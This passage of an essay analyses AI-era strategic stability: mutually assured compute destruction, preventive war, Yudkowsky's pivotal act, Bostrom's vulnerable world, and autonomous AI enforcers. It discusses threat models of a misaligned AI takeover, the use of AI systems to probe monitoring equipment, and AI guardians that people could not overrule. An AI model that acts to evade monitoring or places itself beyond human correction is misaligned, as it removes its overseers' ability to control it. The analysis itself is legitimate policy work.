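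1a3orn's critique of *AI 2040* raises the concern that a government might use the power to destroy chips for reasons unrelated to AI. If China's economy depended less on chips than America's, China might gain by destroying everyone's. An unstable American president might destroy them over an unrelated quarrel. 1a3orn also asked whether the plan, which leaves the two presidents to bargain and threaten over each dispute, would be a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis. One of the plan's designers replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than no deal, and invited suggestions for a better procedure.

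### Detecting, destroying and choosing to destroy

Davidson sees three challenges for MACD. The first is to detect a violation quickly and reliably. If an intelligence explosion in 2040 could take as little as a day, an inspector who needs several days to be sure is too slow. The cheating country could also copy its new model and methods elsewhere before losing its data centres, which would give it a head start in the race to rebuild. It might have millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, although people strengthening the equipment also need to study its weaknesses.

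The second challenge is to destroy the data centres quickly. A country planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson suggests keeping each country's military away from its own data centres and from the countries that host them, which would partly address this. This would be easier to arrange in Mongolia, which borders only Russia and China, than in a country where American troops are already stationed.

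A third AI power makes destroying compute harder to arrange. If Europe caught up, it would presumably put some data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. Neither superpower could then destroy all of Europe's compute alone, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also cheat together, and the United States would be unable to stop them.

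Davidson worries most about the third challenge, whether a government would really choose destruction. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows the other would retaliate, so neither attacks. If governments followed the same logic under MACD, neither would destroy the other's data centres, since it would then lose its own, and a government that cheated would go unpunished. For MACD to succeed, a government has to start a destructive exchange even though nobody has attacked it.

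### The choice after a rival cheats

Suppose the United States breaks the deal and China finds out. China can destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it can leave both countries' data centres standing and join the race. The table gives illustrative payoffs to China, assuming that destruction completely removes the risk of a misaligned AI taking over. This assumption makes destruction look better than it probably would be.

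| China's choice | If a race would end in an AI takeover | If people would stay in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Destroy** | −40 | −40 |
| **Race** | −100 | −20 |

China loses 20 by racing even if people stay in control, because the United States started first and will probably win. On these numbers, China should destroy the data centres only if it thinks the chance of a takeover is above 25 per cent. If it must also lose its factories and robots, its loss from the destruction rises from 40 to 60, and the chance has to be above 50 per cent. If the United States has already copied its model elsewhere and would win the race to rebuild, the loss rises to 70, and the chance has to be above 62.5 per cent.

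A government will therefore carry out the threat if it considers a takeover almost certain, but not if it mainly fears losing to its rival. Davidson notes that leaders change and public support for the deal may fade. A country that wants to cheat could wait until the other side has a sceptical leader. Companies would also fight hard to stop the destruction of their property. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and MACD would require far greater sacrifices across the whole economy.

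The longer leaders debate whether the evidence is good enough, the worse their choice becomes, because the cheating country gets closer to moving its model to safety and destruction achieves less each day.

The threat also restrains China more than it restrains the United States. Each country would keep some old chips in storage, where the other could not destroy them, and by Davidson's figures the United States would have ten times as many as China. If both lost their data centres in 2040, China's compute would fall from more than half that of the United States to a tenth. China would therefore fall further behind in the race by carrying out its threat, while the United States would extend its lead.

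### Preventive war

Threats of sabotage follow an old pattern in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that governments can't always avoid such wars by bargaining, because a rising state can't bind itself to its promises. It can promise to treat its neighbour well, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise. Fear of the terms it will have to accept later can be enough to make the declining state attack, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

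Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the size and speed of a shift in power affect whether it leads to war. The rising state can offer concessions to keep the peace, but only from what it has now. War becomes likely when the coming shift is too large for any immediate concession to offset.

A simplified calculation shows how strong defences affect this problem. Let L be what a state expects to lose once its rival finishes a new system, p the chance that an attack would stop the project, and C what the state would lose from the attack itself. Attacking is better than waiting by pL − C. Suppose C is 100 and the rival can offer at most 500 to prevent the attack.

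| Chance that an attack succeeds | Loss above which no payment is enough |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,200 |
| 20% | 3,000 |
| 5% | 12,000 |

Hardening helps a great deal here, because at 5 per cent odds the expected loss has to be ten times as large as at 50 per cent before the rival can no longer buy peace. But a government that expects to lose its independence, or expects everyone to die, may well put the loss above 12,000, and it would then attack even though it expected to fail 19 times out of 20. Fear of a future system can therefore make success worth so much that the earlier condition for a peaceful world, that an attack is worth less than it costs, fails without any change in today's weapons.

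The most useful concession the rising state could offer its neighbour is to stop its project. But the neighbour has to be able to check that it has stopped, and this is harder when the territory is closed and well defended.

Hardening can itself be the shift that a rival fears. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran's nuclear programme was approaching a "zone of immunity", where it would be too well protected for an Israeli attack to stop. Much of the concern was about Fordow, an enrichment site inside a mountain. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States bombed Fordow. Governments had other reasons for the war, but a half-built shelter does give an enemy a reason to attack before it is finished. A world moving towards strong defences could therefore be most dangerous just before they were complete.

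States with little AI of their own might be the first to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A country that expects to catch up by stealing the leader's models has a good reason to wait, but better security removes that reason by preventing the theft.

The fear is greatest when a new system threatens nuclear weapons. An article from LawAI argues that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, but that if AI threatens that deterrence, countries will take great risks to keep their ability to strike back. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead. Governments can disconnect their command systems from outside networks, and an attack with swarms of tiny drones might still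 leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. If governments were confident that some warheads would survive, they would feel less pressure to go to war, so hardening a nuclear arsenal may be safer than hardening a data centre.

History also suggests that governments start such wars less often than a simple calculation implies. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration considered striking China's nuclear programme, but the United States did not attack before China tested a bomb in 1964. Governments doubt their forecasts, and their people rarely want a war over something that has not happened yet. This reluctance is encouraging for peace, but it also makes a threat to bomb a rival's data centres less believable.

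### The pivotal act

If states can't police one another, a single actor might do it for them. Building one safe AI doesn't stop the next team from building a dangerous one, so Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the first team with a sufficiently powerful aligned system must use it for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that melts all the world's advanced graphics chips, but said this was only meant to show roughly how much power the AI would need and was not the actual plan.

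A pivotal act has to work inside every territory, including the best defended. If hardening protects a country's chips, the act fails there and that country can continue developing frontier AI. If the AI can melt the chips anyway, the country was not a defended territory, and the team that controls the AI can presumably destroy other things too. That team would have become a decisive actor, even if it intended to melt some chips and then retire.

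The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to this approach in a 2022 essay on "pivotal act" intentions. He argued that a company planning to shut down everyone else by force gives competitors and governments a reason to fear it, and they may race harder or try to stop it. Outsiders would also find it harder to work with the company, and its employees would find it harder to trust one another. Critch rejected the assumption that the people who build the AI must also control the world's chips. He thought clear demonstrations of danger could persuade governments to control the chips through many institutions instead.

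Critch's warning about provoking others is convincing, because MAIM is based on the same fear. The alternative depends on persuading governments in time. In 2026, public warnings from the heads of several AI companies did not persuade Washington or Beijing to slow down, though a stronger demonstration might. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international agreement whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI recalls. This would leave enforcement to governments rather than an AI, but their aircraft would still have to get past the datacenter's defences.

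### Policing a vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers technology in general and compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if making a nuclear bomb had been as easy as heating sand in a microwave oven. Even if only a tiny share of people wanted to destroy a city, there would have been enough of them to ruin the world.

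The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually discover something that makes such devastation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it is governed. At present, states can't reliably prevent every individual from doing something terrible, no institution can reliably stop every state, and people's motives vary widely. The remedies Bostrom considers are policing good enough to stop almost anyone before they act and global governance strong enough to stop any state. The most extreme illustration of such policing is a device that everyone wears, with cameras and microphones that let officials step in at once.

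Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is certainly true, and he warns that such powers could help a tyranny to last. He also favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, which is close to Buterin's programme. They disagree about cases where protection isn't enough. Buterin thinks thorough policing needs a hegemon and is a danger in itself, while Bostrom thinks some inventions might be so destructive that a world without such policing would not survive.

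Policing frontier AI doesn't yet require anything like a camera on every person, because training takes large numbers of specialised chips and police could concentrate on factories and data centres. Bostrom's case becomes much stronger if someone discovers how to train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, because inspectors would then have to watch almost everybody. In either case, the police need to be able to enter every country. A state with strong defences could refuse them entry unless the global authority was strong enough to overcome those defences.

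### Handing the decision to AI

People might hesitate to carry out a threat as damaging as MACD. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. A country could then no longer hope that a nervous or sceptical leader would let it cheat, and the response would take minutes instead of days.

Automatic enforcement makes mistakes much more dangerous. Suppose two countries each have a system with a 1 per cent chance a year of acting on a false alarm. Over ten years, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the systems does so, which would destroy most of two economies. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Evidence of forbidden AI research would usually be less clear than a report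 of missiles.

The idea also conflicts with the view, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed to Trump and Xi after their November 2026 meeting, that any major military operation should involve a human. A misaligned enforcer would already have weapons and permission to use them, so a government would have to trust it more than almost any other system.

Plan A would eventually go further and give aligned AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that if a president tried to seize power and launch the missiles for no reason, the AI controlling them would refuse. Alexander sees a broken agreement or a nuclear war as misaligned people doing bad things, which aligned systems would prevent. Davidson similarly wonders whether aligned AI could enforce a ban on dangerous software indefinitely.

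Such a guardian might be much better than a human ruler if it were aligned, since nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. But if it turned out not to be aligned, people could not overrule it. Each country might have its own guardian, which would avoid a single point of failure. The guardians would then have to either agree on what to enforce, which would make them a decisive actor together, or be able to defeat one another's defences.

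The pivotal act, global policing and enforcement by AI all bring back the power that hardening was supposed to make unnecessary. Buterin thinks the schemes differ importantly in how much of that power they need. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, he praised MACD because, if it works, any of two to five actors could trigger a worldwide "compute winter", but none could shut down only the people it disliked while exempting itself. An actor that can only stop everybody, greatly harming itself in the process, has much less power over others than one that can choose its targets. It would still have a kind of dominance over countries that can't trigger a shutdown, and those countries would have to leave their own data centres open to attack for the scheme to work.
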